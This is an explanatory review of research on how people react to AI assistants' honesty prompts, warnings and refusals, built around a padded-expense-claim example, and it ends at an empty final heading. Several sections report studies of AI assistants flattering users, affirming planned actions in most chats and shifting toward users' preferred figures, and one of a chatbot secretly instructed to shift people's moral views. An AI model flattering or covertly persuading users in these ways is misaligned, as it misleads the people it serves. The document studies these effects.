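# How people respond to honesty messages, warnings and refusals from AI assistants

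## The kinds of message and how people's responses are measured

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for letters, forms, homework and tax returns, and some of what they ask for is dishonest. The assistant may then advise the person to be truthful, point out a risk, or decline. Research on how people respond to such replies draws on behavioural ethics, the experimental study of why people break moral rules, and on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do to one another by talking.

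Suppose an employee paid £38 for a work dinner, lost the receipt, and asks an assistant to write up the claim as £60. The assistant could write it as asked. It could also respond with an honesty prompt, a message that asks or reminds a person to be truthful, such as advising her to put down what she paid or reminding her that she is about to sign a statement of truth. Or it could give her a warning that the finance department compares claims with card records and that a false claim may count as fraud, and leave the choice to her. An honesty prompt appeals to her wish to be an honest person, whereas a warning about card records can work even on someone who doesn't care about being honest.

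Partial compliance is harder to define. The assistant gives general information but withholds the usable details, and it may or may not admit to withholding them. For example, it might explain how companies usually treat meals without receipts, but not provide any wording for the false figure. Researchers use similar terms differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, count a reply as partial when it delivers a recognisable part of what the user asked for. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a "partial refusal" is a reply that carries out the request and adds an ethical remark or a disclaimer. By that definition, an assistant that wrote the £60 claim and added a note about fraud would have partly refused, although the employee got exactly what she wanted. A finding that people like "partial" replies is therefore hard to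 interpret without knowing which kind they saw.

In a refusal the assistant does not do what she asked, whether or not it says so. An assistant that returned a claim for £38 without comment would also be refusing. Most refusals come with a reason. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) draws the main distinction, between refusals that present the request as something the assistant is unable to do (capability refusals) and those that present it as something the assistant ought not to do. Li and colleagues use more categories. They put 200 harmful requests to 16 models, and 77% of the replies did not deliver what the request asked for. Of those, 70% justified the refusal by the harm, impropriety or illegality of the request (ethics-based refusals), 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Some of the requests were as serious as violent crime, so the shares for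 expense claims could well differ. In a further 2% of cases, a filter (a system that stops certain requests or outputs before the person sees a result) blocked the exchange and only an error came back.

Developers also write guardrail messages, which are added to a model's own instructions to discourage misconduct. These are meant for the model, and the employee would normally never see them.

All the replies described so far concern the user's honesty. Assistants also send messages about themselves, such as that they are AI, are unsure of an answer or cannot open an attachment. People call both kinds "honesty" messages, and the confusion does some harm, because someone who trusts an assistant more for admitting uncertainty has not become more truthful on an expense form. Refusals that cite a lack of capability are hard to classify. Telling the user that the assistant cannot edit the form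 is candid if true, but it is a false excuse if the assistant could edit the form and is refusing because of the false figure.

The reason given for a refusal also affects who takes the blame. Li and colleagues draw on older studies of human excuses, in which pleading inability puts the blame on the speaker, citing rules puts it on an outside authority, and objecting on moral grounds puts it on the person who asked. That person may lose face, the self-image a person claims in conversation. The sociologist Erving Goffman introduced the idea, and the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish for others' approval, and negative face, the wish to act without imposition. A refusal threatens both. Advice and corrections can too, as *Does Machine "know" interpersonal pragmatics?* (2026) notes, so using an honesty prompt instead of a refusal does not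 necessarily avoid the threat. People even make face-saving moves towards robots, which have no face to lose, according to research cited in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025). Reactance is a different response, the urge to resist a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom. An employee who drops the claim out of embarrassment is protecting her face, while one who raises it to £70 because a program told her what she must not do is showing reactance. Li and colleagues looked only at what models wrote, so their counts show how often a reply might provoke such feelings, not whether anyone had them.

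### Why people cheat by less than they could

Most people who can lie for money without any risk of detection don't tell the most profitable lie available, though economists long assumed they would. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people weigh the gain against having to see themselves as dishonest, and that a small enough lie doesn't change how they see themselves. In their experiment, people took a short test and earned money for each correct answer. According to the summary in *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), those who marked their own sheets claimed about 10% more correct answers than those whose sheets the experimenter checked, and nobody claimed a perfect score. Similarly, an employee filling in the expense form can turn £38 into £45 and still think of it as rounding, but can't think of £200 that way.

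The 2008 paper, *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, also reported that a moral reminder reduced cheating, but that result did not hold up. FORRT's public record of replications lists a joint effort of 19 replications with 4,674 people, in which those who got the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more solved problems than those who got a neutral one. That difference is close to zero and in the opposite direction from the original result. This casts doubt on the reminder's effect, but the observation that people stop short of the maximum rests on much broader evidence.

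Most of that evidence is in *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016, revised 2019), which pools 90 studies with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and stakes up to 500 times higher made hardly any difference. The paper then models a long list of possible motives formally and reports new experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to rule motives out.

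In one experiment, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had got the high-paying result. When the real chance of that result rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. People who mind looking like liars would respond to the odds, because claiming a common result is more believable, whereas people who mind only the act of lying would not. People exaggerated less in another experiment, where a computer made the draw so the researchers could later check the result. Changing what people believed about other participants' claims had no detectable effect. Two models fit the results of all the tests, and both assume that people want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

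It is less clear whom people want to appear honest to. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi had 137 people pay themselves from an envelope of coins and drop the remainder in a box by the door, so that nobody could connect a person with an amount. Of these people, 33% took the maximum, compared with 29% of 140 people who left their envelopes on their desks, a difference that could easily be chance. People may partly want to appear honest to themselves. Modesty explains little of the restraint, because when the same researchers let 34 people name their own payoff, with no die and so nothing to lie about, 29 took all of it.

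On this account, an employee who already thinks of £45 as rounding doesn't believe she is lying. A general appeal to honesty may therefore not affect her unless it also changes how she sees the number.

### The die-roll task

The most common way to measure this kind of cheating comes from Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. A person rolls a die in private and types in the result, and the pay rises with the number typed. In their version, the experimenters stayed out of the room and told people to roll several times but report only the first roll, so the die left on the desk wouldn't show the result that counted. Nobody can tell whether a given person lied, but researchers can detect lying in a large group by comparing its reports with the results expected from a fair die.

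An honest group averages 3.5 and reports a six one time in six. Suppose that a share *p* of people always report a six and everyone else tells the truth. The sixes then come from all of the liars and from one in six of the rest, which gives

*p* = (share of sixes − 1/6) / (5/6)

The average moves as well, from 3.5 towards 6, and so

*p* = (mean − 3.5) / 2.5

Say 1,000 people take part and 250 report a six. The share of sixes is 25%, and the formula gives *p* = 10%. That checks out: 100 people who always say six, plus a sixth of the other 900, make 250. The average would be 3.75, which also gives 10%. (About 17 of the 100 will have rolled a six anyway, so the number of actual lies is nearer 83.)

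The two estimates agree only because every liar in this example reports a six. If 300 of the 1,000 people instead add one point to any roll below six, the average is again 3.75, and the formula for the mean again gives 10%. But only those who rolled a five add to the number of sixes, so the share of sixes is 21.7% and the formula for sixes gives 6%. The number who lied is 250, or 25%. The formulas give different estimates, both far too low, because small lies raise the average only a little and mostly don't produce a six.

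Real groups look more like this than like the simple case. In the original experiment, a five paid the most, five Swiss francs, and a six paid nothing, so five replaces six in the formulas. The 389 first-time participants reported as follows.

| Payoff claimed (francs) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of participants | 6.4% | 7.2% | 11.6% | 12.6% | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Share with an honest group | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

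Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated from the share of people claiming the top payoff that at most 22% lied to the full. The average claim was 3.52 francs, against 2.50 if everyone had been honest, and the formula for the mean puts the share of full liars at about 41%. Much of the gap between the two estimates comes from the excess of fours. If nobody lies in order to earn nothing, the 6.4% who claimed zero all told the truth. Since one roll in six pays zero, multiplying that share by six gives 39% as the maximum share of people who would have been honest whatever they rolled.

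Abeler and colleagues compare studies using the formula for the mean, which measures how much of the possible gain people took. They say that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell from such data how many people lied or by how much. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) puts the average claim in die-roll tasks at 4.24, which makes *p* about 30%, while its count from the lowest number suggests that up to 52% of people lied. If an honesty prompt lowered the average from 4.24 to 4.0, the group would have become more honest, but the average alone would not show whether fewer people lied or the same people told smaller lies.

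Other laboratory tasks have limitations too. People reporting a coin flip can't tell a small lie, and Gerlach and colleagues estimate that only about 30% of people lie in that task. In the self-marked test that Mazar, Amir and Ariely used, some false claims are honest miscounts. In sender–receiver games, one player sends another a true or false message about which option pays better. The researcher can see each lie, but lying costs the other player money, which may make people less willing to do it.

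Lying about die rolls is related to some extent to dishonesty in everyday life. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), which used a die-roll task to compare advice from machines and from people, cites studies that link the task to fare-dodging and unexcused absence from work. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) adds misconduct at school and deceptive selling. The links show that people who cheat on the task also tend to cheat in these settings, but not that a message which reduces lying about dice will reduce padding of expenses.

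The level of cheating also varies with the set-up. Among people who reported their own rolls to Köbis and colleagues for a few US cents a roll, about 95% counted as honest, compared with at most 39% in the Swiss experiment. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which means that striking results are published more easily than dull ones. The safe comparison is between people in the same experiment who did and did not get a message, in groups large enough for luck with the dice to even out.

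### Ratings, choices, logs and field outcomes

Much research on assistants doesn't observe whether people behave honestly. The cheapest method is to show people a reply and ask how helpful, fair or irritating they find it. These ratings record what people say they like, often about a situation they only imagine, and someone who imagines a refusal doesn't lose £22 because of it. Earlier work on AI advice had asked for opinions about hypothetical cases, and Leib and colleagues set their experiment apart by observing what people did with real advice. The wish to look honest probably affects ratings too, since people can praise an assistant that urged honesty without giving anything up, and decent people are expected to do so.

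Asking people to choose between two replies, or between two assistants to keep using, shows which one they prefer, and the choice is harder to fake when they have to live with it. But an employee may prefer an assistant because it pads her claims, so the reply people choose may well be the one that leaves them less honest.

Chat logs record what real users typed when they had something at stake. Li and colleagues took 68 of their 200 requests from a public collection of real conversations. Logs can show whether a person rephrases, argues or leaves after a refusal, but not what the person does outside the chat. An employee who stops typing after a warning may have claimed £38, typed £60 herself, or opened another assistant. Comparing people the assistant refused with people it helped can also mislead, because those it refused had usually asked for something worse.

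Field outcomes, such as claims filed, taxes declared and fares paid, come closest to measuring honesty in real situations. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi describe a study of newspapers sold from an unattended box, where more than 30% of customers paid something but the average payment was only a third of the price. The payments alone cannot distinguish customers who were dishonest from those who had no coins. Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in the laboratory than in the field, so laboratory levels cannot be assumed to apply elsewhere. Field outcomes can also change for several reasons at once. If a company's expense claims fall after it adds a warning, it cannot attribute the drop to the warning if people also travelled less that month. It would have to show the warning to a random group of claimants, withhold it from the others, and compare what the two groups claimed.

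## Advice to be honest or dishonest, from machines and from people

Suppose the assistant tells the employee to claim the £38 she paid, or tells her that everybody rounds up and £60 will be fine. The best evidence on whether either remark would change her claim comes from Leib and colleagues, who had people read a short piece of advice before a die-roll task. The advice urged either honesty or lying, and was written by either a person or a language model. Advice to lie made people lie more, but advice to be honest had no visible effect. It also made no visible difference whether a person or a model wrote the advice. The result about lying is solid, but the one about honesty is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests.

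### The advice experiment

The researchers first recruited 367 people online to write advice for strangers who would do the die-roll task. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader reported truthfully, and the others if a reader reported a six. Each text had to be at least 50 words long and discuss only the decision about what to report, without giving specific numbers or mentioning the writer's bonus.

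To produce the machine advice, Leib and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available language model with six billion parameters, which is primitive next to current assistants. They trained one copy on the honest texts and another on the dishonest ones, and had the two generate 302 new texts. Two coders who did not know the experimental conditions then checked samples of the human and machine advice. A text passed if both coders found it coherent and clear, agreed that it encouraged honesty or dishonesty as intended, and saw no broken rules. About 79% of the machine texts passed, compared with 57% of the honest and 65% of the dishonest human texts. After a further check on grammar, the researchers drew 20 texts of each kind at random, 80 in all. The experiment therefore compares human and machine advice that people had already screened for quality.

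Another 1,817 people did the die-roll task for 50p per point, with a one-in-ten chance of being paid. One group of 213 read no advice. The rest were in eight groups, one for each combination of honest or dishonest advice, human or machine writer, and known or unknown source. People in the "unknown" groups were told only that the writer was equally likely to be a human or a machine.

The table gives the results for the group without advice and the four groups that did not know the source of their advice. The last two columns give the share of people who always claim a six, calculated with the two formulas from the previous section.

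| Advice | Average report | Sixes | Full liars, from the average | Full liars, from the sixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% | 20% | 5% |
| Honest, machine | 4.01 | 21.9% | 20% | 6% |
| Honest, human | 3.93 | 19.3% | 17% | 3% |
| Dishonest, machine | 4.60 | 32.4% | 44% | 19% |
| Dishonest, human | 4.59 | 38.9% | 44% | 27% |

All five averages are above the 3.5 expected from honest reports, so people lied even when they had just read advice not to. Advice to lie raised the average by about 0.6 and at least doubled the estimated share of full liars under either formula. The two formulas give very different estimates for the group without advice, 20% and 5%, as would be expected if most of the liars there claimed a four or a five rather than a six. Dishonest advice seems to have made it easier for people to lie by claiming a six. People reported more sixes after human advice than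 after machine advice, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

### Whether honesty advice really did nothing

The average was 0.019 higher with honest machine advice than without advice. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.276 to 0.314. Without advice, the average was 0.49 above the honest average. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with honest machine advice having any effect from a 57% reduction in cheating to an increase of nearly two-thirds.

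Pooling all four honesty groups narrows the range a little. In their online appendix, Leib and colleagues report that the average with honesty advice is 0.017 lower than without it, with a standard error of 0.115, which gives an interval from about −0.24 to 0.21. The advice could still have removed a quarter or a third of the cheating, but the data are hard to reconcile with it having removed most of it.

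Dishonest advice also had more room to change the average than honest advice did. From 3.99, the average could rise by 2.01 before everybody claimed a six, but it could fall by only 0.49 before everybody was honest. Dishonest advice raised it by about 0.6, or 30% of the possible rise. Honest advice could not have had an effect that large, because a fall of 0.6 would have taken the group below the honest average. If honest advice had produced 30% of the possible fall, the average would have dropped by 0.15, which an experiment of this size would detect only about one time in four. This group was also more honest than most. Gerlach and colleagues' average for die-roll tasks, 4.24, would have left room for a fall of 0.74, about 50% more than in this group.

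The Bayesian results can't establish that honest advice does nothing, because no Bayes factor in the online appendix compares honest advice with no advice. A Bayes factor measures how much better one explanation predicts the data than another. The explanation that the kind of advice matters predicts the data about 285 trillion times better than the explanation that it doesn't, but that comparison covers all three conditions (no advice, honest advice and dishonest advice), and the effect of dishonest advice is enough to account for the result. A second comparison favours leaving out the writer and the disclosure by more than two million to one, which is good evidence that those made little difference.

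The appendix prints all the texts, and some of those urging honesty are poor. One of the machine's texts tells the reader to make sure that "both dices" show the same number, though the task uses one die. Another urges honesty and then recommends getting as high a number as possible. One text by a human writer mentions that nobody will penalise a false report. About a dozen of the 40 texts consist partly of warnings, mostly baseless, that readers could be disqualified or lose pay, or that "the computer can see everything". Readers had just learned that their roll was private, so they had good reason to doubt this. The experiment used 40 short texts like these and showed each reader one of them once, so it can't rule out that someone could write better advice.

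Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the size and significance of the main estimates. That makes errors in the analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis added no new participants, so the interval is as wide as before. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model.

In an older experiment by the same team, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), 1,572 people read advice from other participants or from GPT-2, a still earlier model, or read none. They played in pairs, rolling a die and reporting the result in turn. Both earned money only if their reports matched, with more for higher numbers. Only first players got advice. Their reports averaged 4.22 with either no advice or honest machine advice, and 4.99 after dishonest machine advice. There was more cheating to reduce than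 in the newer experiment, but honest advice still produced no visible reduction. Two such results make a strong effect less likely. In this game, however, an honest low report also cost the partner money, so first players had loyalty as well as greed as a reason to ignore the advice.

Brief, generic advice to be honest probably has little or no effect. Encouragement to cheat seems to have a larger one, which is a reason to filter it out whether or not one also adds encouragement to be honest. These findings don't necessarily apply to pledges and reminders at the moment of signing, where people are asked to do something different.

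### What people thought about lying after the advice

After the task, Leib and colleagues asked people how appropriate, common and justifiable it was to report a number higher than the one rolled. These are the average answers, on scales from 0 to 100, from people who did not know whether their advice came from a person or a machine.

| Reporting too high is... | No advice | Honest machine advice | Dishonest machine advice |
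|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 25 | 22 | 34 |
| Common | 66 | 63 | 75 |
| Justifiable | 29 | 29 | 41 |

Advice to lie moved all three answers by about ten points, while advice to be honest hardly moved them. One simple explanation is that people already knew that lying was wrong and already thought that many others did it. Advice to be honest would then tell them nothing new about the first and wouldn't contradict the second, but advice to lie would give them an excuse they had lacked. Many of the dishonest texts argue that it is only a game, that nobody will know and that nobody gets hurt.

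The explanation fits the idea that people lie as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People answered these questions after reporting their number, so those who had lied may have decided afterwards that lying was common and excusable. For this reason, Leib and colleagues don't draw a causal conclusion.

Shifting blame to the adviser does not explain much of the effect of dishonest advice. People rated responsibility on a scale from 0 ("I am fully responsible") to 100 (the adviser is fully responsible). Those who knew the source of the advice assigned about as much responsibility to a machine (28 on average) as to a person (27). Among those who did not know the source, the rating was 26 for people who had read dishonest machine advice and 24 for those who had read honest advice. If blame-shifting made the dishonest advice work,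 this gap would probably be larger.

People who had read advice to be honest reported less guilt than people who had read nothing (4 versus 8 out of 100), although on average they had cheated about as much. The advice may have reassured the honest majority that they had done the right thing, or made the others less willing to admit to guilt. Either way, a designer who asked users how they felt after an honesty message would get encouraging answers even though the message had not made them more honest.

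### Whether the source matters

Rules on AI often require a system to disclose that it is a machine, but this disclosure didn't make people warier of dishonest advice in the die-roll experiment. After dishonest machine advice, reports averaged 4.62 among people who knew that a machine had written it and 4.60 among people who didn't. The confidence interval is also consistent with disclosure having cancelled up to 40% of the effect of the advice. The Bayesian comparison above is better evidence because it uses all eight advice groups and addresses the question directly.

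The wording of the disclosure may have weakened its effect, though. Readers were told that the algorithm had learned from other participants' written advice, so they could reasonably have taken the text as secondhand human advice, which is not quite how people think of ChatGPT.

Without disclosure, people could not tell whether a machine or a person had written the advice. Leib and colleagues offered £1 to 20 randomly chosen participants if they guessed the writer correctly, and 401 of 803 people guessed right. According to the appendix, people answered "machine" about 57% of the time whichever they were reading, so they were right about 57% of the machine texts and 43% of the human ones.

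Advice from people is not necessarily more honest than advice from machines. In a further part of the experiment, with 793 more readers, the writers earned the same amount as their readers. Of the 20 human texts that the researchers drew from this group, 16 recommended lying, as did 11 of the 20 from a model trained on such texts. Average reports in these groups ranged from 4.26 to 4.57, compared with 3.99 without advice. An employee who asks a colleague who pads their own claims may be no better off than one who asks an assistant.

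The source of advice did seem to matter in *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), which tested advice in three economic games about cooperation and sharing. Players preferred human advice to advice from generative AI and were willing to pay more for it. They also cooperated more and gave more after receiving human advice. But the content differed too. In the published version, Babin and Chauhan (2026) describe the human texts as more specific and more concerned with norms, while the AI texts contained guided reasoning and focused on risk and strategy. Advice that treats a sharing game as a strategic problem might well make people less generous, whoever wrote it. Leib and colleagues had trained their model on the human texts and screened both kinds in the same way, so their comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of who wrote the advice. The contrast between the two studies suggests that the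 content of an assistant's advice matters more than the fact that it came from an assistant.

Advice can also change how other people see the person who received it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let evaluators spend some of their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly or generously after receiving advice. Evaluators punished selfish people more if they had ignored advice to be generous, and less if they had followed advice to be selfish. They saw people as more responsible when the selfish advice they followed came from an AI rather than a human, but did not punish them more. Nobody was watching in the die-roll task. When a company keeps chat logs, honest advice on the record makes an employee's false claim look worse, so the advice might have an effect that it lacks in private.

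### Advice that changes moral judgements

Studies in which people only judge what is right tend to find larger effects. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Participants first read an answer from ChatGPT, which at the time would argue for either side. Of those who read an answer in favour of pushing, 63% thought it was right, compared with 25% of those who read an answer against it. Participants knew that the adviser was a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence on them.

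The same three researchers then tested whether the advice influenced people because of its arguments. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people read either the full answer or only the sentence with the recommendation. Half of them saw the text labeled as coming from a "moral advisor" instead of ChatGPT.

| Label and text | Advised to push: share who thought it right | Advised not to push: share who thought it right | Difference |
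|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Giving reasons did not make ChatGPT's advice more influential and, if anything, made it slightly less so. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a horrible choice accept any recommendation that gets them out of it. That would help to explain why this advice worked in both directions while advice about die rolls worked in only one. Hardly anyone is unsure whether it is honest to report a two as a six, so die rolls pose no dilemma to escape. However, the study had no group without advice, so it can't show whether advice to push and advice not to push were equally powerful.

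Advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT may have had slightly less influence. The difference was smaller with that label in both pairs of groups and in the 2023 study, where it was 38 points, compared with 55 for a moral advisor. In the later study, however, the researchers found no significant differences between the four groups. People's stated views of the adviser were a poor guide to how far they followed it. Among those who took the advice, people who thought it came from ChatGPT attributed less moral authority to their adviser than the others did, but rated the same words as more plausible. They may have been justifying their answer after the fact.

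These studies all used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022. By the time of the second study, ChatGPT no longer took sides on the trolley problem, so the percentages show how people respond to a confident recommendation, not what advice an assistant would give them today.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether conversations with a chatbot, rather than single answers, have a lasting effect. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. For half of the acts, they spent five minutes discussing the case with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating. For the other half, they chatted about a harmless topic such as cats and dogs. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating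 fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average among the 26 people with full results rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and then to 4.7 after two weeks.

The immediate shift looks real, but it is less certain that it lasted. The chatbot always argued for ratings closer to the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people give them a second time. To check for this drift, the researchers looked at ratings of acts that people had not discussed. Those ratings had not moved straight after the chat, but the high ones had fallen by the follow-up two weeks later, so some of the apparent persistence is probably drift. Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by a chatbot may outlast persuasion by people, but they had no human persuader for comparison and rely on an older finding that conformity to other people's opinions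 fades within about three days.

The change in judgement had little effect on how much punishment people thought each wrongdoer deserved. Punishment ratings moved a little straight after the conversation, but the overall effect had gone two weeks later, and arguments for leniency did not significantly reduce the ratings at any point. These ratings are also only opinions, so if a new view of how wrong something is barely affects them, one can't assume that it affects what people do. A chatbot could persuade the employee that padding claims is worse than she had thought, and she might still claim £60.

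### Flattering and candid advice

Real assistants seldom tell people to lie. More often they are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with users and approve of what they have done. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic and more candid assistants on quarrels between people. Participants who got the sycophantic version were less willing to take steps to repair the quarrel, by 28% in a study where they read a hypothetical chat and by 10% in one where they chatted live. They also trusted the assistant more, rated its replies higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

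The flattering replies mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often and said less about how that person might see things. This may be why people who received them were less willing to make amends, although Cheng and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. The figures compare two assistants with each other, so candour may have raised people's willingness as much as flattery lowered it. If so, the result is more hopeful than the one for honesty advice, because mentioning someone the user has stopped thinking about adds more to the conversation than telling her that honesty is important. The smaller effect in the live chats is probably the better guide to ordinary use, but even there people only said what they would do, and nobody checked whether they apologised.

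Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured people's conduct and used a current model. Some of their 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and others served as advisers. Before deciding, some people discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and a third group had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told people which kind of adviser they had, but about a third of those with a human adviser did not believe it.

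People liked the machine much more than the human advisers and found it more rational, trustworthy, convincing and inclined to agree with them. The chat logs support that last impression: the model affirmed the person's intended action in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Maier and colleagues consider this a fairer comparison than the one by Cheng and colleagues, who also found AI more sycophantic than people, because most of Cheng's human replies came from Reddit, where users expect to argue.

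Average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the model (£25.80), to a person (£28.30) or to nobody (£30.40). These figures are compatible with the model having reduced donations by as much as £10, so they are not evidence that its advice was harmless. But a large lead in trust and perceived quality can occur without a measurable change in behaviour. The results provide little evidence about the effect of candid advice, because hardly anyone received any. The model never outright challenged what the person planned, and human advisers did so in only 3% of conversations.

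The amounts that the advisers suggested help to explain the result. When the model named a figure, it averaged £36.70, and the human advisers' figure averaged £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, with no user to talk to, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it moved most of the way towards what people already had in mind. An assistant that firmly recommends honesty when a tester asks about expense claims may likewise move towards the figure an employee has in mind if the employee has already decided on £60.

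## What to filter and how to frame the way people give instructions

A company that lets employees file expenses through an AI assistant can discourage padding by using a filter that stops the assistant from suggesting or writing false claims, by adding honesty prompts, or by changing what employees have to type or click to get a claim written. For example, asking "How much did you pay?" makes it harder to lie comfortably than asking "How much would you like to claim?"

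The advice experiment suggests starting with the filter. Only the advice to lie had a visible effect, so removing dishonest advice may do more than adding honest advice. But the researchers gave dishonest advice to hundreds of readers, and if an assistant suggests padding a claim only once in a thousand conversations, a filter will have little to remove. The readers also hadn't asked for the advice. An employee who requests a £60 claim has probably made up her mind, and she can type the figure herself if the assistant refuses. The filter would also have to let honest requests through and catch dishonest ones, which are easier to recognise when worded as "make it £60" than as "get me back as much as you can".

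The case for filtering is stronger when the assistant fills in and submits the form itself, because a refusal then stops the false claim as well as the encouragement. Most of the evidence on this comes from the 13 delegation experiments by Köbis and colleagues, which cover both what people ask machines to do and what the machines then do.

### How the form of an instruction affects honesty

In the first of the four main studies, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. One group typed in the numbers themselves. The others were principals, who gave instructions to an agent, in this case a simple program that reported the numbers for them. Some principals wrote rules stating which number the program should report for each possible roll. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program on: one accurate,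 one sometimes inflated, and one in which every report was a six. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the second study, with 801 people, delegating was optional, and about half of those who could delegate did.

| How people reported the rolls | Honest (approx.) | 95% interval, delegation compulsory | 95% interval, delegation optional |
|---|---|---|---|
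| Typed the numbers themselves | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Wrote rules for the program | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Chose training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Set the dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The figure for the dial looks worse than it is because only the extreme accuracy setting counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have had a one-in-seven chance (14%) of counting as honest, which is close to the share of honest people the researchers observed. With training data, the chance was one in three. Random choices can't explain all of the cheating, though. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* (2025), a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial chose the most profitable setting. If they had chosen at random, only a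 sixth would have done so.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit leaves the method to the machine and can claim, even to herself, that she never requested a lie, whereas someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has spelled one out. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?*, co-author Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it. The researchers link the pattern to moral disengagement, thinking that lets a person do wrong without feeling responsible.

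Two results fit this explanation less well. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, even though they had to state the lie in full, which the researchers hadn't expected. And people who could choose whether to delegate were no more willing to do so with the dial than with rules. If they wanted deniability, more of them should have delegated when offered the dial. Delegating may itself make people less honest, perhaps because writing a rule about possible rolls feels less like lying than typing a false number under the roll on the screen. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes a follow-up in which Terrucha and Köbis used similar interfaces in games that pit self-interest against cooperation. Delegating itself appeared to change what people chose there too.

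### Explaining the dial and relabelling it

Showing people exactly what the dial would do did not make them measurably more honest. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether people cheat with the dial because they don't know its effects. All 788 participants used the dial, and half could preview what the program would report at each setting for ten sample rolls, and what the reports would add up to. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (every report a six), the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. People with the preview hadn't ignored the information, since they looked at 7.5 settings on average, against 2.8 in the other groups, and predicted the program's reports more accurately.

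Framing the same choice in different words did change the settings people chose. When the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the average setting fell from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people choosing the honest end rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the opposite end fell from 31% to 20%.

So if deniability explains the cheating, it seems to depend on what people call the request, since knowing the request's consequences didn't deter them. But some people who saw the neutral labels may not have realized they were cheating, because the labels didn't include the word "cheating." "Maximize profit" sounds like a legitimate aim in a paid online study. People who saw that label found high settings more acceptable, and they rated themselves as more honest than the other group rated itself, although they had cheated more.

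An employee who thinks of £45 as rounding is in a similar position. No company would label a button "maximize cheating", but it could label a box "amount on your card statement" instead of "amount to claim". Engelmann and colleagues didn't test wording that mild, and it may well have less effect. Even after the renaming, 70% of their participants were less than fully honest, whereas about 75% of the people who wrote explicit rules were honest. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different experiments and six of the dial's settings count as dishonest. Still, I expect an assistant that requires people to state the true figure to do more good than one that gives a vague goal a sterner name.

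Köbis suggests in *Tempted to cheat?* that regulators limit vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive areas such as finance. Companies can also let people do the task themselves. In the later studies by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants who had tried both doing a task and delegating it said they would rather do such tasks themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. But when people in the second study had a real choice, about half delegated.

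### Handing over responsibility to ChatGPT

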